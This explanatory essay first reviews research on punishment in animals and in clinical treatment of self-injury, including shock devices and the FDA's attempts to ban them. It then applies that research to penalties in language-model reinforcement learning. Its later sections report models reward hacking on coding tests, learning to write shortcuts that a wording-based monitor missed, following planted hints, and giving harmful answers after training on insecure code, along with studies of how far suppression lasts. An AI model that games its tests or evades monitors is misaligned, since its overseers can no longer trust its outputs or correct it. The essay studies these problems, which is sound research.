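In 2002, Dorothea Lerman and Christina Vorndran reviewed research on punishment to see how it could improve treatment. They relied heavily on animal experiments because clinical studies had left many questions open. Clinicians had often shown that punishment could reduce dangerous behavior quickly, but they had much less evidence on how long the reduction lasted. Lerman and Vorndran concluded that the field still needed to learn how to fade out punishment without losing the reduction. Fading it out would pose little difficulty if punishment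 usually eliminated the behavior.

In 1969, Ivar Lovaas and James Simmons reported on three children who injured themselves. When they left children alone in a room, with no attention for self-injury, it declined gradually over several days. Painful shocks stopped it almost immediately, but it returned when the shocks ended. The suppression also held only in particular places and with particular people, much as punished rats press the lever again in a different box.

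### A girl who put objects in her mouth

Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán (1974), in *Effectiveness of Several Suppression Procedures in Eliminating a High-Probability Response*, described a 14-year-old girl with severe brain damage who kept putting leaves, paper, insects and other objects in her mouth, and had nearly suffocated several times. The researchers watched her at home for an hour a day for two weeks. She had something in her mouth for 45 to 100 percent of each hour.

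They first tried time-out, which punishes by briefly removing access to anything rewarding. When the girl took an object, they shouted "No!", took it away and put her in a dark room for a minute or two. Eventually she went a two-hour session without taking anything. In five more sessions they shouted but no longer used the dark room, and she took only one object. When they left her alone and watched through a one-way mirror, she started taking objects again.

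Next, the experimenters put food on one side of a table and inedible objects on the other. When she chose an inedible object, she received a half-second shock of about 1 milliampere to the ankle. After no more than three shocks, she stopped choosing them. The experimenters disconnected the electrodes and ran another 90 sessions of 15 trials each. She never took an inedible object in those 1,350 trials, with an experimenter present.

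When the experimenters then reconnected the shock and left her alone with the objects, she took four in the first ten minutes, so her earlier record did not show that the behavior had been eliminated. The experimenters then varied the consequences.

| Consequences while the girl had access to inedible objects | Result |
|---|---|
| Shock for each object, three sessions | Fell from four objects in ten minutes to one |
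| No shock, two sessions | Rose slightly above the starting level |
| Shock for each object, and food for each minute without taking one, seven sessions | One object in all seven sessions |
| Food for each minute without taking one, no shock | Rose far above the starting level |

Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán compared the final rise to results with animals, such as Azrin's pigeons, which pecked faster for a while after shocks ended. The starting level of four objects in ten minutes comes from the first session with shock. The shocks may already have been holding her back, in which case the small first rise could have been a return to normal. The later rise is harder to explain that way, because she ended up far above her highest rate at home, which was 22 objects in an hour, or slightly less than four in ten minutes.

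The food also did not keep the behavior suppressed after the shock stopped. It may have helped while both were in use, but the experimenters introduced the food and reintroduced the shock at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown.

In the last procedure, the experimenters held objects against the girl's mouth and slapped her face if the object was inedible, ten times in each of 15 sessions. These slaps were not punishment in the usual sense, because she had not picked anything up, but they may have made her afraid of the objects themselves. The experimenters then left her alone and came in to slap her only if she took an object, while pieces of banana appeared in a cup on the other side of the room. By the end of 17 sessions she had stopped taking objects, and she took none in three more sessions without slaps or banana.

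This is the girl's best result, but it covers only three sessions. An adult came in only when she took something, so as long as she took nothing, she, like a rat that has stopped pressing the lever, could not find out that the punishment had ended.

At home she was still taking objects. The researchers asked her family and the maids to slap her for it, but they didn't do so reliably, so the researchers took over for 15 minutes a day. Within a week, punishments fell from 12 a day to one. But the girl had also begun to spit out whatever was in her mouth just before the daily inspection, so she was evidently still putting things in her mouth when no one was checking.

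### Longer treatment with shock devices

A device can punish a behavior almost every time it occurs, which a family may not be able to do. In 1990, Thomas Linscheid and colleagues tested a device called the Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System on five people who had hit their heads or faces for years despite other treatments. A sensor worn on the head detected each blow and triggered a brief shock to an arm or leg. Self-injury fell almost immediately to near zero.

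The device made punishment immediate and consistent without needing an adult present. This could help suppression spread from one room to another, because the person wears the source of the shock everywhere. But the person can also tell when punishment is in force by feeling whether they are wearing the device. The near-zero rates come from people who were wearing it.

A follow-up can truthfully report five years of suppression whether or not the punishment has continued. Suppose a man wears a device for five years that shocks him each time he hits himself, which he does about once a month. His treatment has succeeded for five years, but the occasional shocks may be the reason. A man who hit himself just as rarely over five years without a device would provide much stronger evidence of a lasting effect.

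The longest use of shock in the United States has been at the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential facility in Massachusetts. In 2020, staff members Nathan Blenkush and John O'Neill published results from 173 people and reported large reductions in dangerous behavior. In 2024, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that about 50 people had treatment plans that included or allowed for a shock device, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. The FDA knew of no other facility that used these devices.

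Since 2011, Massachusetts has permitted this treatment only for people who already had a court-approved plan for it, so most of those 50 people had probably been under such a plan for 12 years or more. The fact that they still had plans suggests that shock had not eliminated their behavior. However, some of them may rarely or never have received a shock by then, and the Center had a reason to keep even unused plans, because a person who gave one up might not have been able to get it back.

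In some reported cases, improvement also lasted after the shocks stopped. In 1989, Richard Foxx and two colleagues published a 52-month follow-up of a man whose treatment for aggression had included shock, a far longer period than anyone watched the rats that stopped pressing a lever. But their report was about a strategy for maintaining the improvement without aversive procedures. The man had moved to a second program, and his good behavior may have depended on it. His improvement therefore cannot show that the first program had removed his tendency to attack people.

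### Why these reports cannot establish elimination

Most of these studies use a *single-case design*, in which researchers compare a person's behavior under different conditions instead of comparing groups. In the most common version, they measure the behavior without treatment, start the treatment, withdraw it and start it again. If the behavior falls each time treatment starts and rises when it is withdrawn, the treatment is almost certainly responsible. The shock sessions with the girl followed roughly this pattern.

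This design gives its clearest results when the behavior returns after treatment stops, so a treatment that eliminated behavior would look less convincing than one that only suppressed it. If shock eliminated head-hitting, the behavior would stay at zero after the shocks stopped, and the researchers could not be sure that shock had caused the change. The person might have recovered from an ear infection whose pain the hitting relieved, or moved to a calmer ward.

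Researchers can avoid this by starting treatment at different times for different people. If each person improves only when treatment begins, the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence, and no one has to withdraw treatment. But then the study may never stop the punishment, which is necessary to test whether it eliminated the behavior. Even a well-run withdrawal shows what happens in only one person, and people may vary as much as Silva's rats did.

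Selective publication may also make lasting success look more common than it is. In a hypothetical example, 40 clinicians each treat one person, and ten of those people stay well after treatment ends. Nine of the ten successes are published, but only three of the 30 relapses are. A reader would find nine lasting successes in 12 reports, or 75 percent, when the true figure is 25 percent. No one knows the real proportions for skin shock. For some questions, the bias could instead make failure look more common, since editors may welcome a surprising failure.

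Nearly all modern programs reward other behavior while they punish the dangerous behavior. A child who hits himself to get help, for example, may learn to ask for it with a card. This is good treatment, but the old behavior could return if the alternative fails, as with rats that have a second way to get food. This could happen when a new teacher ignores the card.

In 1973, Lovaas and three colleagues followed up 20 children with autism who had gone through a broad program that included both rewards and punishment. One to four years after treatment, the children whose parents had learned to continue the program were still improving, while those who had gone to institutions had gotten worse. The study did not test punishment alone, and the two groups of families may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that conditions after treatment, and not only the treatment itself, may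 affect what a follow-up finds.

A proper test of elimination would stop both the punishment and the special rewards, then observe the person in new places and with new people for months. Clinicians have good reason not to run this test, because someone who started hitting their head again could lose their sight. Some people have detached their retinas this way.

### Ethics and regulation

Many critics think that clinicians should not use shock even if its effects last. The United Nations has called the practice torture, according to Axios' *Court overturns FDA ban on school's use of electric shock devices* (2021), and members of the Association for Behavior Analysis International voted in 2022 to oppose it under any condition. Disability Rights California supported comments to the FDA arguing that shock is not treatment and that there is no reliable evidence of long-term benefit. The Rotenberg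 Center replies that it uses shock only for people who have exhausted other treatments. The FDA banned the devices for self-injury and aggression in 2020, citing risks that included burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. An appeals court overturned the ban in 2021 because the agency had exceeded its authority, and Congress later gave it that authority, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026). The FDA proposed a new ban in 2024 and still planned to finish it in 2025, RAPS reported. It then missed a deadline of May 2026 and moved its target to November, according to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*. In late October, the ban was not on the government's list of rules awaiting White House review (*Executive Order Review Search Results*). The FDA does not appear to have issued it since, so the Center can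 apparently still use the devices.

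## Which features of a machine-learning penalty correspond to intensity, immediacy and consistency?

A clinician who punishes a behavior with shock decides how strong to make it, how soon after the behavior to deliver it and how many incidents to punish. Developers make similar decisions when they train a language model to stop doing something, such as cheating on a test. Because the training is a calculation, a formula shows some effects of these decisions directly.

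A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are billions of adjustable numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model produce several outputs for a prompt, score them, and adjust the parameters.

### What a negative update does

Most of this training uses some form of policy gradient. For *G* outputs sampled for a prompt *x*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the basic update as

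change in θ = η × (1/*G*) × Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ|*x*).

Here θ stands for the parameters, η is the learning rate, and π(*y*ᵢ|*x*) is the probability of output *y*ᵢ. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ|*x*) makes that output more likely. The advantage *A*ᵢ measures how much better or worse the output scored than a baseline, usually the average score. A negative advantage reverses the direction, so the output becomes less likely.

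Because the advantage is calculated relative to the other outputs, an output that earns 0.5 receives a negative update if the others earned 1. In contrast, giving one rat two pellets does not punish another rat that gets one.

In an invented example, a model answers a problem with 6 on 60 percent of attempts, 7 on 30 percent and 2 on 10 percent. It answers 6, which is wrong, and the advantage is −1. The update lowers the model's score for 6 by η × (1 − 0.6) and raises the scores for 7 and 2 by η times their probabilities. If the learning rate η is 1, the chance of a 6 falls to 44 percent, while 7 rises to 44 percent and 2 to 12 percent. The 7 gained the most because it was already the most likely alternative, and it would have gained just as much if the right answer had been 2.

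This redistribution explains how Zhu and colleagues could improve models by penalizing wrong answers alone. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and gave each wrong answer an advantage of −1. The table shows the percentage of test problems that one of their models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems.

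| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Both, with a standard method | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalties alone worked almost as well as the standard method on a single attempt. They also preserved the variety of the model's answers, which training on correct answers alone reduced. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small. The set has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two problems.

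Zhu and colleagues used models that were already good at mathematics, so probability taken from a wrong answer had a fair chance of going to a right one. Performance also declined when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they added back the reward for correct answers at a tenth of its usual weight.

### Five possible matches

In the table below, "mathematical" means that the training feature's effect follows from the update formula. "Suggestive" means that the two features resemble each other but may not work the same way.

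| Animal punishment | Language-model training | Type of match |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Penalty size times learning rate | Mathematical, but some methods cancel the penalty size |
| Immediacy | How precisely blame reaches the responsible tokens | Suggestive |
| Consistency | Share of bad outputs detected | Mathematical, if false alarms count too |
| Sudden onset | Looser limits on each update | Suggestive |
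| Another way to earn the reward | Good outputs already among the samples | Mathematical when training compares outputs with one another |

### Intensity

The learning rate multiplies the advantage in the update formula, so doubling either one doubles the push against a penalized output. The two are less interchangeable in practice because Adam, a widely used method of applying updates, divides each parameter's update by a measure of how large its recent updates were. If developers multiply every advantage by ten, Adam largely cancels the change.

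A more serious complication comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method that compares a group of outputs for the same prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give its advantage as

*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model produces three good outputs and one bad one. The developers give each good output a reward of 1 and are choosing between −1 and −10 for the bad one.

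| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, −10 | −1.75 | 4.76 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 2.75, 2.75, 2.75, −8.25 |

With the division, a penalty ten times as large produces exactly the same update whenever a group contains only two different rewards. *GDPO* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which two outputs with rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 2.

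The size of the group matters more than the size of the penalty. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a single bad output has an advantage of −1.73 in a group of four and −2.65 in a group of eight, regardless of the penalty's size.

Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticized this division for giving some questions more weight than others, and the variant without it became known as Dr. GRPO. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms that changing the scale of two-valued rewards still changes the advantages if training subtracts only the mean. Zhu and colleagues had to drop the mean subtraction too, because if every answer in training scores −1, subtracting the mean makes every advantage zero.

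Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same cancellation with a bonus instead of a penalty. Language models did simulated household tasks and earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, their scores differed mainly in the bonus, and standardization magnified that difference. The largest advantages were about the same size at bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and at each weight the model ended up completing almost no tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to about the level of models trained without the bonus.

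The cancellation is only partial when a group contains three or more different rewards. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs that passed a set of visible tests. The model could cheat, for example by printing the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and the instructions came close to encouraging this. A monitor used the model's internal activity to give each program a cheating score from 0 to 1. The reward was 1 for passing the tests, minus the cheating score times a penalty weight.

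Without a penalty, between 82 and 91 percent of passing programs cheated. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the figure was 81 percent. It fell to 30 percent at a weight of 1 and to between 1 and 5 percent at weights of 2 and 10.

A hypothetical group of four programs shows why the results might change so sharply and then level off. One program passes the tests without cheating, two fail without cheating, and the fourth cheats, passes and gets a cheating score of 1.

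| Penalty weight | Reward for cheating | Advantage of honest pass | Advantage of each honest failure | Advantage of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 10 | −9 | 0.74 | 0.49 | −1.72 |

At a weight of 0.5, cheating still scores better than an honest failure, and the update makes cheating more likely even though the monitor caught it. Once cheating ranks last, a much larger penalty adds little. In this example, the larger penalty also makes honest failures more likely, but Jiang and colleagues saw no clear sign of this effect. Honest passes made up about 30 percent of attempts at weights of both 2 and 10.

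Like most of the animal experiments on intensity, this one measured behavior while the penalty was in force. Longer training sometimes made up for a weaker penalty. With a weight of 1, cheating disappeared from the passing programs after the researchers extended training.

### Immediacy

The time between an output and its penalty has no effect in itself. Developers could score an output a week after the model produced it and, if the parameters had not changed, calculate the same update. The update does depend on which tokens the penalty covers. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so if a 500-token solution goes wrong at token 400, the update also penalizes the 399 tokens before the mistake.

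Penalizing wrong answers can hold back correct answers that contain some of the same reasoning. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on mathematics questions. For each question, they started from the same model, made a single GRPO update and checked how the probability of the correct answers had changed. Some correct answers became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. Without the negative updates, their probability usually rose much more. The problem was worst when the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

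Removing all negative updates lowered one model's average performance by 1.3 percent. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens that most hindered correct answers, which improved results in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

A longer output can also weaken the penalty on each token. The original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each output, so an advantage of −1.73 becomes −0.0173 per token in a 100-token answer and −0.00173 in a 1,000-token answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones, and that Dr. GRPO corrects it.

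A penalty for a whole answer falls on tokens that had nothing to do with the mistake, much as a delayed shock can closely follow a press that did not cause it. But animals may also give a later shock less weight, whereas GRPO gives the first token in an output the same advantage as the last.

### Consistency

In another invented example, undetected cheating earns 1, detected cheating earns −1 and honest work earns 0.5. If developers detect a share *d* of the cheating, its average reward is

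(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × (−1) = 1 − 2*d*.

This is less than 0.5 only when *d* exceeds 25 percent. Below that, cheating earns more reward than honest work, even though some of it brings a penalty.

With a larger penalty, developers should be able to detect cheating less often and still deter it. If detected cheating earns −10, the average reward for cheating is 1 − 11*d*, where *d* is the detection rate, and *d* needs to exceed only about 4.5 percent. Similarly, longer shocks made up for less consistent punishment in Storms and Boroczi's rats.

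Standardization removes most of that benefit. Suppose each group has two honest outputs and two that cheat, and the developers detect each case of cheating independently with probability *d*. If they detect neither, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so both cheating outputs get an advantage of +1. If they detect one, its advantage cannot fall below −1.73, however large the penalty. The last column of the table below gives the detection rate at which the average advantage of cheating falls to zero.

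| Reward for detected cheating | Detection needed to make cheating pay less on average | Detection needed with standardized advantages |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 42% |
| −10 | 4.5% | 37% |

If cheating is caught 10 percent of the time and then receives a reward of −10, it earns an average of −0.1, much less than honest work. The standardized updates still make cheating more likely. The exact thresholds depend on how many outputs in the group cheat, but a rare, severe penalty is a poor substitute for more frequent detection when training standardizes rewards within each group.

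False alarms matter too. Rad and colleagues analyzed training with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. An accepted answer earned 1 and a rejected answer 0. They found that the direction of learning depends on

*J* = chance of rejecting a bad answer − chance of rejecting a good answer.

If *J* is positive, bad answers become rarer, and the checker's errors mainly slow this down. If *J* is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by deliberately corrupting the rewards while training a model to write programs. The model's accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

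*J* corresponds to contingency in rat experiments. Shocks that don't depend on a rat's pressing can still reduce the pressing through fear, but in Rad and colleagues' model a *J* of zero has no systematic effect on the bad answers. The threshold in the cheating example is 25 percent rather than zero because undetected cheating there earns more than honest work.

Training itself can also lower the detection rate. When Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on a simpler monitor that checked only the program's wording, the model learned to write shortcuts with few comments, which the monitor mostly missed. By step 240, cheating had returned to 46 percent of the passing programs in training. The girl who spat out objects just before an inspection had similarly learned to avoid detection without giving up the behavior.

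### Sudden onset

Many training methods limit how far one batch of outputs can change a model. Zhu and colleagues used a common limit called clipping, set at 0.2. Once a token in a penalized answer falls to 80 percent of the probability it had when the model produced the answer, the penalty on that answer stops lowering the token's probability. The limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of the whole answer can fall much further. If ten tokens each fall to 80 percent of their original probability, the answer becomes about 11 percent as likely as before.

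Looser limits resemble a sudden introduction to strong shock because they allow a more abrupt change. But Miller's rats became less responsive to punishment after gradually increasing shocks, and nothing in the formula implies that small updates make a model resist larger ones.

A penalty that starts small and grows would match Miller's procedure more closely. In the invented group of four programs, it could backfire for a different reason. While the penalty weight was still 0.5, the updates would make cheating more likely, so the larger penalty would later have to reduce a stronger tendency to cheat. Jiang and colleagues did not test an increasing penalty.

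### An alternative response

When all the outputs in a GRPO group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If a model cheats in 95 percent of its outputs, about 81 percent of groups of four will contain only cheating outputs, and a model that always cheats would never be penalized.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They had trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They measured how often a model switched to the planted answer on questions it had answered correctly without the hint. For the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the rate was 71.9 percent. They then trained it using GRPO with groups of four, giving +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one, and the rate ended at 74.8 percent.

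After the researchers briefly trained the model on examples of honest answers, GRPO reduced its cheating rate to 1.3 percent. They explained that some of the sampled answers were now honest, so GRPO could compare the cheating with them. In a larger model, GRPO reduced the rate from 70.3 to 6.6 percent without this preparation.

Groups with identical rewards are common in ordinary training too. Bay and Yearick calculated that, on a large set of mathematics problems, 44 percent of groups of eight would provide no training signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the hardest problems contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones.

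The desired output may also be too rare for the model to learn it from rewards. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing an exact movie quotation. A model that already produced it in about 3.5 percent of samples made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent did not learn it. Partial credit for closer attempts can overcome this problem.

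The penalties used by Zhu and colleagues do not depend on a comparison, so they would still reduce cheating if every output cheated. But the probability would shift to whatever the model was next most likely to produce, which might be another way of cheating. A rat punished for pressing one lever can press a second one instead if it is available, and this kind of training similarly needs a good alternative to the penalized output.

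### Why the pressure fades

A rat that rarely presses the lever rarely receives a shock. Similarly, a model receives no direct penalty for an output it does not produce during training. The average push against a bad output therefore weakens as that output becomes rarer.

The table shows how quickly this happens when a model can produce only a good or a bad output and a perfect checker scores the good one 1 and the bad one 0. The push is the average change in the model's internal score for the bad output at a fixed learning rate. The last column uses Bay and Yearick's result for very large groups.

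| Chance of the bad output | Average push without standardization | Average push with standardization |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.032 |

Standardization slows the fading because it gives a bad output a larger negative advantage when bad outputs are rare. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) adds that wrong outputs to which the model assigns low probability can have an especially large effect when sampled. Their average effect still approaches zero because they appear so rarely.

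For GRPO with a perfect checker, Rad and colleagues calculated that the chance of a bad output eventually shrinks with the square of training time, so ten times as much training would leave about a hundredth of it. If the checker sometimes rejects good answers, ten times as much training would leave about a tenth. The chance stays above zero in both cases, however long the training lasts.

Suppose a model still cheats once in 10,000 outputs. In 8,000 training samples, it has a 45 percent chance of never cheating, so training may neither penalize the cheating nor reveal it. In a million conversations with users, the same model would cheat about 100 times.

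### Fear and recovery

A language model doesn't have to feel anything like fear for a negative update to work. Fear can make a rat stop pressing a lever even when the shocks had nothing to do with the lever. A penalty can also affect outputs that did not cause it, but this happens because the same parameters produce all of a model's outputs. An update that makes one output less likely can also make similar ones less likely, as it did with the correct answers in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

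Punished rats sometimes recover, pressing more after a few weeks in their home cages without any retraining. A model whose weights haven't changed gives the same probabilities for the same prompt a month later as on the day the penalties stopped. A penalized output can still reappear by chance if its probability is above zero, but it becomes more likely only if someone changes the prompt, the way the model selects its tokens, or the weights.

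## Do penalized behaviors in language models return after further training?

Developers often keep training a language model after penalizing one of its behaviors, and companies that build on an open model also train it further. Each round of training changes the model's weights, so a behavior that penalties had made rare could become common again without anyone intending it.

He and colleagues, whose first attempt to penalize cheating in a small model failed, trained models to misbehave and then suppressed the misbehavior in several ways. They then trained the models again, a step they call *reactivation*, to see how much of the misbehavior returned.

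### Two models trained to misbehave

The first model cheated by following hints. He and colleagues took 2,000 multiple-choice questions with worked solutions and added hints to 80 percent of them, each pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Some hints looked like a grading program or a leaked answer key, and others reported a professor's opinion. In the solutions that the model learned to imitate, a remark about the hint and a decision to follow it interrupt the reasoning, which then continues as if there had been no interruption and ends with the wrong answer.

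This training raised the cheating rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to 70.3 percent. The original model already switched to the planted answer on 26.1 percent of the test questions it got right without a hint, so 26.1 percent, rather than zero, is the fair baseline for a suppressed model.

To make the second model, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, a method from earlier work by Betley and others. The examples contained only code, yet the model also gave harmful answers on many other subjects, such as suggesting expired medications to a bored user. Another language model scored 800 of the trained model's answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, and 29.5 percent scored below 30, which counted as misaligned.

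### Suppressing the cheating

To suppress the hint-following, He and colleagues used 1,000 new questions, all with misleading hints. In supervised training, the model imitated solutions that ignored the hint and reached the correct answer. GRPO worked as before, with four answers per question, and any answer other than the correct one or the planted one earned −0.2. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the cheating solutions the model had first imitated. Alongside it, training on questions without hints was meant to protect the model's other abilities.

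They also designed PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) to address a weakness of GRPO. As cheating becomes rare, the model hardly ever starts an answer that is heading for the planted option, so it gets little practice in turning back from one. To supply that practice, the researchers save a stock of cheating answers before suppression. During training they cut these off at random points and have the model continue them, alongside answers it writes from scratch. Only the continuation affects the score and the update, so a model that starts partway through a cheating answer can still earn the reward by working out the right one.

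On GPT-OSS-20B, supervised training cut cheating to 5.9 percent, GRPO to 6.6 percent and PEARL to 2.0 percent, all far below the original model's rate. Gradient ascent, the closest of these methods to pure penalty, lowered the rate only to 44.7 percent. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent produced the lowest rate, 0.6 percent, but the model then got fewer than 1 percent of the hinted questions right. He et al. found that gradient ascent made models' answers less coherent, so a low cheating rate after gradient ascent is not a sign of honesty.

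When GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, it also cut the model's accuracy on questions without hints from 46.8 to 25.1 percent. PEARL reduced cheating to 1.6 percent without supervised training first, presumably because continuing half-finished answers from different points gave it a better mix of good and bad answers to compare.

A model could learn not to answer with the planted letter while its reasoning still points to it. To test for this, He and colleagues checked 30 hinted questions. Before suppression, 33 percent of the correct final answers followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option. After suppression, the figure was 7 percent or less with every method.

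### How much of the cheating came back?

He and colleagues then trained the suppressed models further in two ways. One used 6,000 worked mathematics and programming problems unrelated to hints, as a company might do to improve a model's reasoning. The other reused the 2,000 examples that had first taught the model to cheat, which is rather like once again giving a punished rat food for pressing a lever. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B cheated, as a percentage.

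| Method | After suppression | After unrelated training | After 500 old examples | After 2,000 old examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating in every row, but the counts are small. After GRPO, the model got about 112 of the 200 test questions right without a hint, so the doubling was from about 7 questions to about 14, averaged over three training runs. It still cheated less than half as often as the original GPT-OSS-20B. The model may have been moving back toward its original reliance on hints rather than toward the cheating that He and colleagues had taught it.

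The old examples had a much larger effect. After training on 2,000 of them, the GRPO model cheated more than the original model had, but only about half as much as it had before suppression. This training made one pass through the examples, in about 16 updates, while the model's first training on them had made three passes, in about 188 updates on smaller batches.

Penalties made little difference to how long the suppression lasted. Supervised training used none, and its results are almost the same as GRPO's.

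Cheating was lowest with PEARL at every stage, including the start. After 2,000 old examples, it had risen by 20 percentage points with PEARL and 30 with GRPO, but this was an elevenfold rise for PEARL and less than a sixfold rise for GRPO. PEARL may therefore have suppressed cheating further without making the suppression harder to undo. PEARL also used up to 12 answers per question in training, while GRPO used four. When GRPO used eight, its cheating rate after 2,000 old examples was somewhere above 20 percent instead of 36.3 percent, so the extra answers could explain part of PEARL's advantage.

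On Qwen3-4B, supervised training on honest solutions held up better than PEARL under further training. After 500 old examples, both models cheated about 7.5 percent of the time, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated less. He and colleagues think this is because the honest solutions dealt directly with the hint. Unrelated training also raised cheating less after supervised training (from 3.9 to 4.5 percent) than after PEARL (from 1.6 to 4.0 percent), although the PEARL model still cheated slightly less.

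Oddly, the unrelated training removed most of the cheating in the Qwen3-4B model on which GRPO's penalties had failed. The model cheated on 74.8 percent of questions before this training and 5.2 percent after it. Its accuracy without hints also doubled, to 50.8 percent, so the worked problems may have repaired damage from GRPO.

### Harmful answers after more insecure code

No particular hint triggered the second model's harmful answers, so He and colleagues could not write examples that targeted the cause. Instead, they used 500 general questions with safe answers written by another model, Claude Opus 4.6. For GRPO and PEARL, a grading model scored each answer.

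Training on unrelated mathematics and programming problems did not bring the harmful answers back. After supervised suppression, their rate fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent during this training. More training on insecure code brought some of them back. The next table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. Its GRPO and PEARL results are for models that first had a short round of supervised training.

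| Model | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS-20B, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Supervised training | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The effects of GRPO lasted longer than those of supervised training in this experiment, unlike in the experiment with hints. The penalties may not be the reason, because GRPO also makes answers that score above average more likely.

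The best evidence for PEARL comes from models trained without the supervised round. GRPO with eight answers per question left about 2 misaligned answers in 800, which rose to about 26 after training on 18,000 examples of insecure code. PEARL had 1 both before and after that training. The two methods had suppressed the behavior almost equally at first, so PEARL's suppression lasted longer in this case. Giving GRPO as many answers per question as PEARL narrowed the gap, but GRPO still ended with 12.

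The same grading model had supplied the training scores and measured the results, so the suppressed models might have learned only how to score well with that grader. He and colleagues repeated the measurement with three other graders. After 18,000 examples, the rates measured with these graders were between 6.5 and 13.3 percent for GRPO and 0.5 percent or less for PEARL.

### Was relearning faster than first learning?

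The first row of the last table provides a relearning test for the harmful answers, like the one used with animals. Over 18,000 examples, misalignment rose by 25 percentage points in the original model, 3 points in the model suppressed with GRPO, and less than 1 point in the model suppressed with PEARL, so relearning was slower than first learning.

This happened with most of the methods. Misalignment reached 25.7 percent, almost as high as in the original, after one method trained the model to recognize its own writing.

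Slow relearning does not prove that the old behavior was gone. The punished rats in the 2022 experiment also relearned slowly, although their habit had probably survived. The language models, unlike the original model, had practiced giving safe answers, and that practice could slow the return of a tendency that was still there.

A fairer comparison would put the original model through the same suppression without first teaching it to misbehave, and then train it on insecure code. If a previously misaligned model relearned faster than this one, that would show that some effect of its earlier misalignment had remained. He and colleagues did not include such a model. For hint-following, they also did not retrain the original model, so we cannot compare how fast the behavior returned with how fast it was first learned.

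### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

A penalty can also suppress the wrong thing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

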